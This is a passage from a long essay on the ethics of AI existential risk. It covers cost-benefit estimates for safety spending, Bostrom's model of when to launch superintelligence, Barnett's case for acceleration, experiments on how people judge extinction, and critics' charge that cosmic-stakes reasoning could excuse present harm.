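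Most of these inputs are deliberately cautious. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 points is more likely. With that reduction, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

The weak point is the estimate of how much the programme would reduce risk, which rests on judgment rather than measurement. Shulman and Thornley support it by asking readers to imagine a large set of worlds like ours and to agree that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. The programme breaks even for living Americans if it lowers the risk by 0.077 percentage points, or about 4% of the danger they estimate for the decade. The pandemic measures have better support, because the United States lost an estimated $16 trillion to COVID-19. Cutting the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points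 is therefore worth $32 billion a year, more than the measures cost.

About $300 billion of the itemized costs are for pandemics, and at most $10 billion are for AI. On the same assumptions, the AI work would pay for itself if it lowered the risk by about one in 50,000. Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for $1 billion of spending implies that $10 billion would lower the risk by one in 10,000, although their estimate covers a century of risk and a 7% discount rate would greatly reduce the value of the later benefits. AI safety can therefore be a good use of public money even if future people are not counted. But the calculation supports a budget in which AI is one item among several, which is a much weaker conclusion than that of the cosmic-stakes argument.

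Shulman and Thornley think this restraint is an advantage. If the absence of future generations would be an overwhelming loss, governments should make extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk. They might have to cut pensions and medical care, pay researchers to stay away from slightly dangerous fields, or build underground colonies whose inhabitants train to restart civilization. Voters would not accept such a policy for long. Many public appeals about AI leave out future people. Shulman and Thornley argue that policies based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as the extreme policy. Longtermists could still persuade people to pay for a few extra projects, such as refuges, that mainly benefit later generations.

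### Forty years or fourteen hundred

The cost-benefit calculation compares prevention with doing nothing. It leaves out what living people might gain from AI, and including those gains can reverse its recommendation.

Bostrom wrote in 2003 that if no living person would survive to benefit from space settlement, sudden extinction would take about 40 years from each of six billion people. That would be a huge disaster, but roughly comparable with poverty, hunger and disease. However, he thought there might be at least a 1% chance that some living people would survive to share in the cosmic endowment, perhaps for billions of years of experience. They would need humanity to survive and the technology to arrive before they died. On the total view, safety comes before speed, but someone who cares only about existing people would have to balance the two.

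In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) works out this balance. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. Global life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30, so people have roughly 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing and everyone kept the death rate of a healthy person in their early twenties, about 0.07% a year, they would live for about another 1,400 years on average (1 ÷ 0.0007).

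Now suppose that launching superintelligence today has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, and that the alternative is never to launch it. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 1 − 40/1,400 = 97.1%.

The high figure comes almost entirely from the assumption that AI would cure ageing. If AI added only 20 years to a remaining life expectancy of 40, the break-even risk would be 33%.

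### Why waiting can still be better

Never launching is a poor alternative to compare with, because people could launch later, when the risk is lower. Bostrom lets safety research reduce the risk by a constant percentage each year. Waiting then makes the launch safer, but some people die before it happens. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful one (1/1,400), and r the continuous rate at which the risk falls. According to his formula, the best time to launch is when the remaining risk has fallen to

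(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r).

If the risk falls by 10% a year, r is 0.105 and people should launch once the risk is down to about 19%. A starting risk of 50% reaches that level after nine years. If the risk falls by 50% a year, it is worth waiting until it reaches 3.4%. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, people should launch at 69%, because waiting longer reduces it so little.

Discounting changes some of these numbers a great deal. If people value each year of life 3% less than the year before, distant centuries count for almost nothing. An expected 1,400 years of life then has a present value of about 33 years, and an expected 40 years has a present value of about 18. The break-even risk for a choice between launching now and never launching falls from 97% to 44%.

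Bostrom also considers diminishing returns, where ten more years matter less to someone who already expects a thousand. He assumes that value grows with roughly the 0.74th power of lifespan. Without discounting, this would make 1,400 years 14 times as good as 40, instead of 35 times, and lower the break-even risk to 93%. This assumption is mildly risk-averse, and implies that people should accept a gamble with a 65% chance of doubling their remaining years and a 35% chance of dying at once.

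The table gives the best delay in several cases. In the last two columns, the discount rate stays at 3% and a year of life after the launch is assumed to be twice as good as a year now.

| Starting risk | Yearly fall in risk | No discounting | 3% discount rate | Discounting, better life | Discounting, better life and diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | None | None | None | None |
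| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | None | 1.1 years |
| 50% | 1% | None | 29 years | None | 4.4 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 11 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |
| 95% | 1% | 31 years | 93 years | 44 years | 46 years |

(The paper prints 14.3 years for the 95% case without discounting, which appears to be a slip, since the formula gives 31.)

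Bostrom expects safety researchers to learn fastest just after they have a system capable of superintelligence, because they can then test it directly. So in many of his scenarios it is best to reach that point quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment, a policy he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He warns that a badly designed pause could drive the work into secret or military programmes, or become permanent.

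People of different ages should also want different launch dates. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the formula implies that someone with ten years left to live should launch at a risk of 48%, while someone with sixty years left should wait until it is 13%. Bostrom adds that giving priority to the worst off would generally favour an earlier launch, because the old and the sick have the least time to wait.

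The best launch date is much later in a model that counts humanity's survival instead of individual lives. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the risk from launching AI against the other existential risks that build up during the wait. Suppose those other risks come to 0.1% a year and safety work again removes a tenth of the AI risk each year. Humanity's chance of survival is then highest if AI is launched when its risk has fallen to about 1%. If the AI risk starts at 50%, that means waiting 38 years instead of nine. Binder was still surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a reasonable gamble for humanity, and worried that selfish developers would accept more.

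### Whose risk it is

Bostrom does not present any of these delays as his overall recommendation. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves the interests of possible future people for later work and states that its analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Bostrom wrote in a reply to comments on the paper on the forum LessWrong that he would not argue that the person-affecting stance was correct. He thinks it is worth examining separately because it may be one part of a more complicated morality.

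The Swedish mathematician Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls this restriction a "deniability clause". He thinks authors are responsible for which calculation they publish first, especially if policymakers may act on it before the others appear. This is a reasonable worry about the paper's influence, but it does not show that the calculation is wrong.

Häggström's more fundamental objection is that the model counts the length and quality of people's lives but not their preferences about what happens after their deaths. He cares about future generations, and he doubts that an average person would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. Bostrom discusses people's concern for their families, but he suggests that it may roughly cancel out, since the old want more time for their grandchildren and the young want help soon for their grandparents.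 This argument doesn't cover the wish for humanity to continue.

Even a modest wish of this kind has a large effect. One LessWrong commenter reran the model assuming that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. With no discounting and a starting risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, this moves the launch from year 9 to about year 20 and lowers the risk at launch from 19% to 6%. So the advice to hurry depends on people caring almost only about their own lives, a stronger assumption than rejecting the total view.

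Another commenter noticed that in the simple model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is equivalent to the certain death of 97% of people. If an AI killed 97% of humanity and let the rest live for 1,400 years, average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42, yet almost everyone would call the killing an atrocity. Bostrom answered that the simple model was not meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable, and that some people care about unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances. Both points are fair, but his more elaborate models also average over people, and launching at a high risk can be optimal in them.

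Häggström also objects that the paper does not mention consent. A patient who chooses surgery risks only their own life, whereas whoever launches superintelligence risks everyone's. He would ask for the consent of a solid majority of the world's people. Bostrom replied to a similar comment that one can study what is at stake without deciding who should make the choice. A supporter of speed could add that delay also imposes deaths on people who never agreed to it, since about 170,000 people die each day from all causes. But delay, unlike a failed launch, leaves survivors who can still choose to launch later.

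### Barnett's case for acceleration

Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, defends faster AI development without denying that future people matter. He doubts that anyone can predict how delaying AI would affect them. He argues that since experts disagree about what a housing policy will do in twenty years, nobody should accept great harm now because of a forecast for the next billion years. He therefore bases his case on people alive today, whom he expects AI to benefit enormously through medicine and economic growth.

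He also thinks that AI differs from an asteroid because AI systems that killed everyone would probably build their own civilization and settle the galaxies. He calls this a catastrophe of replacement. Eight billion people would die, but the universe would not go to waste, so he thinks we should weigh those deaths against the lives that AI could save. An AI that could invent the technology to destroy us could probably also cure ageing.

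Barnett would accept a year's delay if it lowered the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay for one point. A simple count of deaths agrees with him, if AI would prevent every death as soon as it arrived:

| Trade | Deaths during the delay | Expected deaths avoided |
|---|---|---|
| One year for ten points | 62 million | 800 million |
| Ten years for one point | 620 million | 80 million |

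Bostrom estimates that a ten-year delay would lead to nearly a billion deaths, which is too high at the present death rate. He notes that new treatments need trials and take years to reach most people, but the delay postpones this whole roll-out, so it would still lead to about 620 million deaths if AI would eventually prevent nearly all deaths. By this count, the delay would be worthwhile only if AI never prevented more than about 13% of deaths.

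The argument about replacement is based on an inaccurate account of Bostrom's position. In his 2003 paper, he already counted a permanent loss of potential as an existential risk, so a universe of machines with nothing valuable in their lives would qualify. Barnett thinks sophisticated AI systems would be conscious and their lives would matter. He may be right, but a 50% chance of this would only halve the stakes.

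His better reply is that delay helps the far future only if it permanently changes what happens, rather than postponing an AI civilization that would come anyway. This is difficult, but a delay could do it by improving the goals of the first powerful systems, if they keep those goals and pass them on.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about how dangerous AI is and whether delay would make it safer. Barnett thinks the chance of extinction is very low and that a pause would hardly reduce it. Aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them, found the faults and fixed them, and he sees the same pattern in newer AI models, which follow instructions better than earlier ones did. A commenter on his post observed that this seems to favour gradual progress over acceleration, since people need time to adapt to each new system. His argument also assumes that people survive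 the failures and can learn from them, as engineers do after an aeroplane crash, which would be impossible if an AI catastrophe killed everyone. Learning from use could still prevent such a catastrophe if weaker systems failed first in similar ways and developers slowed down long enough to fix the faults.

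## How the framing persuades, and what experiments have measured

Many readers first meet the cosmic-stakes argument through an image, such as an ocean of tears or a child with a long life ahead. These images make the argument easier to feel, but some also introduce assumptions that its critics reject. Psychologists have tested how people judge extinction when they read about long or utopian futures. Campaigners have tested which warnings about AI the public responds to. Several of the best-known appeals now concern people alive today.

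### Empty rooms and tears of joy

Bostrom opens *Astronomical Waste* by saying that, as he writes, suns are "illuminating and heating empty rooms" and "our great common endowment" of usable energy is running down. This is loss framing, which means describing something as a loss when it could also be described as a gain not yet made. Nobody has ever lived near those suns, so Bostrom could have written about the enormous good of settling them, and on the total view the stakes would have been the same. But people usually mind a loss more than they welcome an equal gain, and words like "waste" and "endowment" suggest that the starlight is already ours. Someone with a person-affecting view would object that an empty galaxy deprives nobody of anything.

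Bostrom also converts the loss from a century of delay into lives per second. At his lower figure of ten trillion per second, a hundred trillion possible lives are lost in the ten seconds a reader might spend on the paper's first sentence. This makes delay feel like an emergency, although Bostrom goes on to rank safety far above speed.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom writes 10⁵⁸ as a 1 followed by 58 zeros. He then represents the happiness of each life by "a single teardrop of joy" and calculates that the tears could fill the Earth's oceans every second for "a hundred billion billion millennia". This estimate is conservative, because the oceans hold about 2.7 × 10²⁵ drops of a twentieth of a millilitre, so 10⁵⁸ tears would fill them about 4 × 10³² times. At one filling per second, that would take roughly a hundred times as long as Bostrom claims.

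A tear is easy to picture, but a hundred billion billion millennia is as hard to imagine as 58 zeros. The image would probably affect most readers about as much with far fewer lives. If digital minds could not be conscious, the 10³⁵ biological lives, at one tear each, would still fill the oceans once a second for more than a century.

Bostrom uses the image of tears to raise the question of the lives' quality, which the zeros can't represent. He counts every life as happy until the end of the passage, where he urges us to make sure that "these truly are tears of joy".

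### Humanity as a young person

Ord begins *The Precipice* by placing humanity in its "earliest infancy", with "a vast and extraordinary adulthood" to come, an image that suits a description of how much lies ahead. In *We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves Without the Wisdom to Ensure That We Don't*, an Edge talk on the same theme, he puts us in our adolescence, "just old enough to be getting ourselves in trouble", which better suits a warning about recklessness. Humanity's age in these comparisons depends on how long we assume it will last. If we scale its whole lifespan to eighty years, its 200,000 years so far make it 16 years old if it lasts a million years, 12 days old if it lasts 500 million, and eight minutes old if it lasts a trillion.

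Most people think a child's death is worse than a ninety-year-old's because the child loses more. Comparing humanity to a young person extends that judgement to the species. But a child who survives will enjoy their own adulthood, whereas other people will live in humanity's future, and they will never exist if humanity dies out. The comparison therefore assumes that failing to create them is a loss. Ord makes the same assumption when he dedicates his book to the hundred billion people before us, the seven billion now alive and "the trillions to come", as if people who may never exist were a group like the others. The comparison also suggests that humanity will become safer as it grows up, which the time of perils hypothesis requires and Thorstad doubts.

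MacAskill opened his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future* by asking readers to imagine living every human life so far, in order of birth. That would take almost four trillion years. If humanity lasted a million years in total, with a tenth of today's population from now on, more than 99% of the reader's experience would still lie ahead. MacAskill took the thought experiment from an essay by Georgia Ray. He admits in his notes that referring to a "first human being" is "a bit of poetic license", because no strict line divides our species from its ancestors.

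He takes a larger liberty by having a single person live all the lives. This turns a sum across many people into one person's self-interest, so anyone who wants a long and happy life has a reason to protect the future. Objections to adding up value across people no longer apply, because the story has only one person in it.

Ord also tells a story that doesn't use this device. In October 1962, the captain of a Soviet submarine ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo for use against American warships. Firing it required the consent of Vasili Arkhipov, the commander of the flotilla, who happened to be on board and refused. Because people respond little to large numbers, this story may persuade more readers than any estimate of the future population, and its persuasiveness doesn't depend on their views about population ethics.

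### How people judge extinction

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Parfit's comparison on the public. Participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. The researchers used 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make recovery seem more plausible. Participants who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dying or between 80% and everyone dying. The researchers counted those who chose the second difference as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

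The main study randomly assigned 1,251 British participants to read one of five versions. The researchers repeated it with 855 Americans and gave two of the versions to 196 Oxford students. The table shows the share who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who gave the expected ranking.

| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control: the three outcomes only | 23% | 19% | 37% |
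| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% | Not tested |
| The catastrophe makes people sterile instead of killing them | 47% | 29% | Not tested |
| A reminder that humanity could have a long future unless it goes extinct | 50% | 39% | Not tested |
| A very long and utopian future unless humanity goes extinct | 77% | 67% | 77% |

Parfit had expected most people to think the first difference greater, and in the control version they did. The zebra and sterility versions suggest why. When the catastrophe kills no people, participants have less immediate suffering to think about and pay more attention to the end of the species. (The effect of the sterility version on Americans was too small to be statistically reliable.)

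The last two versions come closest to separating the size of the future from its quality. The reminder about a long future raised the share by 27 percentage points in Britain and 21 in the United States. The utopia, in which war, crime and depression have disappeared and people are much happier than today, raised it by about another 27 points in each country. Both length and quality therefore seem to matter. A long future alone persuaded only about half of the British participants.

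The separation is imperfect, however. The reminder states only that humanity "could" have a long future after a catastrophe, while the utopian version states that it will recover and then last for a very long time. The utopian version also adds that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. Some of the extra 27 points may therefore come from certainty about recovery or sadness about lost culture. No version described a short-lived utopia. None gave a number of future lives either, so the study can't show whether people would care more about 10⁵⁸ lives than about 10¹⁶.

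The percentages leave out people who ranked the outcomes differently, including anyone who didn't think extinction was the worst of the three. If we count them, the British share still rises from 19% in the control version to 67% in the utopian one.

In a separate survey of 183 Americans, Schubert and colleagues asked whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence. The average answer was near the middle of the scale. Participants also expected the future to be about as good as the present. People can therefore find the loss of a utopia terrible without holding the total view or believing that a utopia is likely.

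The researchers also recruited 71 people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. Of the 28 who read the control version and gave the expected ranking, 24 found extinction uniquely bad. That belief may have led them to the cause, or they may have learned it from others already working on the cause.

### Whether higher stakes change priorities

People can think human extinction would be terrible and still want governments to put other issues, such as healthcare, first. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) found that about two-thirds of American participants and 70% of Chinese participants thought extinction in the next hundred years would be bad. When asked about extinction by itself, 63% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. But when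 another group of Americans ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

These participants' median estimate of the probability of extinction this century was 5% in the United States and 15% in China. However, the median American thought the probability would have to reach 30% before prevention deserved top priority, and the median Chinese participant said 40%.

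Coleman and colleagues then tried to change people's priorities in two experiments. In the first, with 1,000 Americans, half the participants first considered a threat to a city of one million people. Judged by expected value, a threat to eight billion people would warrant the same priority at a probability 8,000 times smaller. Thinking about the city lowered the median threshold for human extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but these participants gave extinction no more priority over healthcare, education and other issues than the control group did.

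In the second experiment, the researchers spent 10 to 15 minutes teaching people to multiply probabilities by consequences, and told them to apply the method to extinction. The lesson didn't change people's priorities, but it lowered their median estimate of the probability of extinction to 5%, compared with 12% in the control group.

This suggests that teaching people to multiply may not persuade them. It is weaker evidence about the cosmic-stakes argument itself, because the threat in the first experiment was the death of everyone alive. A description of the 10¹⁶ people who might live later could have a different effect.

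Some people already care a great deal about the far future. In *The case for longtermism*, Syropoulos, Law and Young (2024) report that about 25% of their participants endorsed longtermism, in four main studies with 4,451 people. They used the Longtermism Beliefs Scale, whose statements come from philosophers' writings about future generations. *Caring for present and future generations alike*, by the same three researchers, reports that longtermists (in a total sample of 4,032 people) also cared more than others did about people alive today, including people outside their own groups. Syropoulos, Law and colleagues (2025) linked impartial concern for future generations to altruism and utilitarianism, but also to people's concern about how others will remember them.

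The 25% figure depends on where the researchers set the cut-off on their scale. Agreeing with the scale's statements is also much easier than accepting that AI safety should take priority over fighting malaria.

### "You and everyone you know"

In April 2022 the blogger Alexander argued in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* that effective altruists were making a strong case sound weak by first asking people to care equally about their descendants in the year 30,000, when they could have said that AI "might kill you and everyone you know". He thought that longtermists and thoughtful people with shorter horizons would rarely disagree in practice. By his estimate, even a one-in-a-million chance of preventing an apocalypse is worth as much as saving 7,000 people alive today, which would cost about $30 million through the best charities. Slow Boring's *What's long-term about "longtermism"?*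 likewise argued that reducing existential risk seems important "even without big philosophy ideas".

MacAskill replied in the comments that he was nervous about promoting a means instead of the goal. People who eat less meat for their health may switch from beef to chicken, which is worse for animals because it takes many more chickens to produce the same amount of meat. Similarly, people who worry about AI only for their own sake may lose interest if progress slows, or may decide that AI could give them "a digital immortality of bliss" and want it sooner. Four years later, Bostrom's calculation for people now alive showed that the worry about people wanting AI sooner was reasonable.

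The best-known public appeals have mostly taken Alexander's approach. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement signed by leading AI scientists and company heads. The statement, quoted in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), calls for making the prevention of extinction by AI "a global priority alongside" work on dangers like pandemics and nuclear war. It doesn't mention future generations, so someone could sign it purely out of concern for people alive today. It also claims much less than the cosmic-stakes argument does, since it puts AI risk "alongside" other dangers.

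In 2009 Yudkowsky warned of a future with almost nothing of worth in it. In 2025 he and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, warned readers of their own deaths in the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

### Which messages work

Tests of these messages give mixed results. In 2024, the research group Rethink Priorities published three pilot studies on the EA Forum. In one, about 2,100 Americans rated several ideas from effective altruism by name, by description or by both, and longtermism did worst in all three formats. In another, about 1,200 British adults rated AI safety, pandemic preparedness and "global catastrophic risk reduction" highest. The researchers estimated that about 70% of people would prefer "effective giving", the second least popular idea, to longtermism.

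The wording may explain part of this. The description of longtermism mentioned effects "hundreds or thousands of years away", while the description of catastrophic risk listed pandemics and nuclear war. MacAskill cites earlier tests by the same group in which longtermism and existential risk did about equally well. One of the most popular messages in those tests was about a good future for our children's children and their children. Guessing is a poor substitute for such tests, since prediction markets on six of the 2024 results got four wrong.

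Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages, drawn from 18 messages on six themes, and chose the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk came last.

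The authors work for organizations that want to mobilize the public, and they recommend talking about jobs and children to win support for rules that would also reduce the extreme risks. Their method only ranks messages against each other, so the lowest-ranked message might still persuade many people. It also measures what people say would move them, which may differ from what they do.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that a phrase like "everyone dies" backfires because people defend themselves against reminders of death. That explanation is doubtful because in 2022 a large project, *Many Labs 4*, failed to replicate a central experiment behind the theory it relies on.

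Hoes and Gilardi tested another worry about these messages, that stories about extinction distract people from the harm AI does now. A *Nature* editorial quoted in *Big bang, low bar* had urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". In three experiments with 10,800 American and British participants, some read five news headlines about existential risk, others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read no headlines.

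The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. In the second experiment, people who read the headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. In the third and largest experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

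This is good evidence that reading a few headlines doesn't crowd out other worries. But Hoes and Gilardi measured opinions right after a single reading. Their results don't show whether talk of extinction changes how newspaper editors divide a limited number of pages, or how research funders divide a limited number of grants.

### Where the cosmic language remains

Experts who debate AI in public rarely argue about the value of the future. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to break down the arguments that guests made on the Lex Fridman podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk. Optimists and pessimists disagreed mainly about what will happen and what causes what. For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both treat human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast AI will advance and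 whether people could recover from its failures. A larger estimate of the future population would not settle that disagreement. The models had to infer the 42.5% of value judgements that speakers left unstated, so some guests may have had the far future in mind without mentioning it.

The cosmic endowment is still a major topic in research on longtermism. Forethought's 2026 case against maxipok, for example, concerns who will control distant star systems and whether to postpone settling them.

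Company leaders also talk about the stars, usually as something AI will help us reach. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told *Wired* in June 2025 that if all goes well, people will "travel to the stars and colonize the galaxy", starting around 2030. In *The Gentle Singularity*, published the same month, OpenAI's Sam Altman speculated that we might go from solving high-energy physics one year to beginning space colonization the next. When SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026, Elon Musk wrote that the combined company would "extend the light of consciousness to the stars".

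Anthropic's Dario Amodei used the image of a young species as a warning in his January 2026 essay on the dangers of AI, *The Adolescence of Technology*. The title comes from a line in the film of Carl Sagan's novel *Contact*, in which an astronomer wants to ask aliens how they survived their own technological adolescence.

Bostrom and Ord treat the size of the future as a reason to accept delay if it makes survival more likely. Hassabis and Altman present the same future as a benefit of building advanced AI, which makes it sound like a reason to build AI soon. Their companies also gain when investors and customers believe them.

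## The charge that cosmic stakes excuse present harm

Critics also call the cosmic-stakes argument fanatical in the everyday sense, which has little to do with small probabilities. They worry that people who believe the whole future is at stake will neglect or even harm people alive now. They make three claims, each of which needs different evidence: that the argument logically permits harm, that believing it leads people to do harm, and that it serves the rich and powerful.

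### "Mere ripples"

The philosopher Émile Torres made a well-known version of this charge in *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (Current Affairs, 2021). Torres starts from the 2002 paper in which Bostrom lists disasters such as the world wars, the Black Death and AIDS, and calls even the worst of them "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". Torres thinks this trivializes the Second World War and the Holocaust, and gives longtermists a "moral excuse" to dismiss similar atrocities in the future.

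The context makes the phrase less callous. Bostrom begins the sentence by calling the events tragic for the people affected. He was explaining why humanity cannot learn to manage existential risks by trial and error, the way it learned to manage disasters that left survivors. Earlier in the paper, he writes that calling a disaster "endurable" does not make it acceptable, and that a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade would be "extremely horrible". His claim right after the "ripples" phrase is harder to defend. He writes that these disasters "haven't significantly affected the total amount of human suffering or happiness". Smallpox, which is on his list, killed some 300 million people in the twentieth century alone, perhaps one in twenty of all deaths.

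Torres also quotes Bostrom as saying that reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four". In *Astronomical Waste* that sentence opens with "For standard utilitarians", which Torres leaves out. *A Harmful Idea*, also by Torres, says that Avital Balwit's defence of longtermism "gets almost everything wrong" and points out that she worked at Bostrom's institute. Her connection to the institute is a good reason to check her claims, but anyone can compare the quotations with Bostrom's papers.

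### The two buttons

Torres has a stronger argument, which doesn't depend on Bostrom's tone. Torres imagines Greaves and MacAskill in front of two buttons. One saves a million living people. The other raises the chance that 10¹⁴ future people will exist by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻⁸. Since 10¹⁴ × 10⁻⁸ is also a million people in expectation, they would have to toss a coin, which Torres hopes the reader would not do.

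This fairly states what the total view implies, and many people will reject the view because of it. But pressing either button is a rescue. Torres then writes that in Bostrom's larger example the right thing is "obviously to sacrifice billions of living human beings", and "sacrifice" suggests killing them. Nobody says that a donor who pays for cancer research instead of bednets is sacrificing human beings, though that donor also leaves people to die whom the money could have saved.

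In his 2016 book *Here Be Dragons*, Häggström, whom Torres quotes, gives an example that does involve killing. The CIA tells the US president that a lunatic in Germany is building a doomsday weapon and has a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out humanity. Nobody knows who or where the lunatic is. Häggström writes that a president who had taken Bostrom's argument to heart might decide to kill everyone in Germany with nuclear weapons.

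If only people alive today count, the lunatic causes 10⁻⁶ × 8 × 10⁹ = 8,000 expected deaths, and killing 84 million Germans to prevent them would be absurd. If we also count 10¹⁴ future people, which is a low estimate, the expected loss is 100 million lives, and the attack would save more lives in expectation than it takes.

A president who calculated more carefully would still refuse, because a nuclear attack on Germany would surely raise the risk of extinction by more than one in a million. This is true, but the defence is uncomfortable because it makes the survival of 84 million people depend on how much killing them would raise the risk of extinction.

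### Rules that limit what people may do

Many longtermists prefer to say that the attack is wrong whatever the calculation shows, because it violates a side-constraint, a rule that limits what people may do in pursuit of any goal, however good. For example, a surgeon may not kill one patient to give their organs to five others. The premises of the cosmic-stakes argument are mostly about which outcomes are better, so someone can believe that a vast future would be enormously valuable and that it would be wrong to murder for it.

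Greaves and MacAskill move from what would be best to what we ought to do only for decisions, such as how to spend charitable money, in which no serious side-constraint applies. In *The Precipice*, Ord warns readers against abandoning their integrity because the cause is so important, and MacAskill makes a similar point in *What We Owe the Future*. *Current Affairs* acknowledges that some longtermists accept constraints.

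However, most people who believe in side-constraints think these can be overridden when enough is at stake. Many would permit killing one innocent person to save a million. If possible people count towards that million, a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of securing 10¹⁴ lives would justify the killing, since it equals a million lives in expectation, and the constraint would protect hardly anyone. Longtermists can avoid this by holding that the constraint is absolute, or that only people who will exist anyway can outweigh someone's right not to be killed. It seems reasonable that someone who never exists has no claim that could justify a killing, but the argument doesn't include this rule, so longtermists have to add it.

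Yudkowsky gave a reason for firm rules that even someone who judges actions only by their results can accept. In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, posted in October 2008, he argued that people evolved to seize power when they could, and to believe sincerely that they were doing it for everyone's good. So if you conclude that cheating or taking power would benefit humanity, that conclusion is itself a sign that your reasoning may have gone wrong. Suppose one in every hundred people who become convinced that humanity needs them to commit a fraud is right. A rule against fraud that all hundred follow would prevent 99 harms and give up one benefit.

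This rule works well when the stakes are ordinary. But if the one justified fraud would have saved 10¹⁴ lives, its benefit could outweigh the harm from the other 99, and multiplying by the size of the stakes could again excuse fraud. The rule is therefore safest for people who don't recalculate it each time the stakes rise.

Moral uncertainty is another way to limit the argument. Someone might be 10% confident in the total view and 90% confident in a view that forbids killing innocent people. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, doubt that this helps much, because the total view still tends to dominate if we add up expected value across theories, the problem that Beckstead and Thomas described. Bostrom and Ord have suggested a "moral parliament" instead, in which each theory gets delegates in proportion to our confidence in it. In this example, 90% of the delegates would vote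 against killing innocent people, however many lives were at stake.

Longtermists also have a practical reason for restraint. To reduce the risk from AI, they need the cooperation of governments, companies and voters, most of whom don't share their view of the future. Few of them would work with a group known to break promises whenever its calculations favoured it.

### Who decides which risks to take

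Cremer and Kemp worry more about what governments might do on the advice of individuals than about what those individuals might do themselves. They criticize a "techno-utopian approach" that combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. Few people hold all three views. In one survey, 23.6% of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% were men. Cremer and Kemp grant that an unpopular view can be true, but they object to a small group, based in a few elite universities and largely funded by very rich people, having privileged influence over risks that everyone bears.

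Cremer and Kemp fear that governments will use the threat of extinction to justify emergency powers, which often outlast the emergency. The danger of nuclear war, for instance, led the United States to give the president alone the power to launch its nuclear weapons. Emergency powers may not save lives, either. Cremer and Kemp cite a study of natural disasters that found more people died where governments used more emergency provisions, after allowing for the size and severity of the disaster.

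Bostrom's writings give this charge some support. In 2002 he argued that states might have to attack a country that was developing nanotechnology capable of destroying the biosphere. Cremer and Kemp quote him as saying that the decision to go ahead with development "must be interpreted as an act of aggression", but omit his condition, "in the absence of sufficient regulation". He also wanted states to try persuasion first and use no more force than necessary, but he still called the strike "a responsibility that must not be abrogated". In 2019 he described a system in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and officers monitor the recordings. He argued that something like this might be needed if an easily made invention could destroy civilization.

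Neither proposal depends on the cosmic endowment, because both deal with threats to people alive now, and a government could abuse either one without appealing to longtermism. The cosmic-stakes argument adds a different danger by weakening the usual reason for leaving very unlikely threats alone. A one-in-a-million threat to eight billion people justifies some spending but hardly a police state, whereas almost any suspicion could seem to justify a police state if 10⁵⁸ lives are at stake.

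Cremer and Kemp want citizens' assemblies to judge such proposals. They think it "vanishingly unlikely" that ordinary people would agree to sacrifice a billion lives for a tiny improvement in the odds of a distant utopia. One objection is that future people cannot vote, and that the Americans whom Coleman and colleagues surveyed ranked extinction below homelessness. This is a good reason not to let citizens set every priority, but a much weaker reason to deny them a veto over dangerous measures, since donors could still spend their own money on safety research.

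Cremer and Kemp don't accuse most believers of wanting to do harm. They compare the risk of misuse to Stalin's use of Marx, who never meant communism to justify dictatorship. The comparison shows that such misuse is possible, but not how likely it is.

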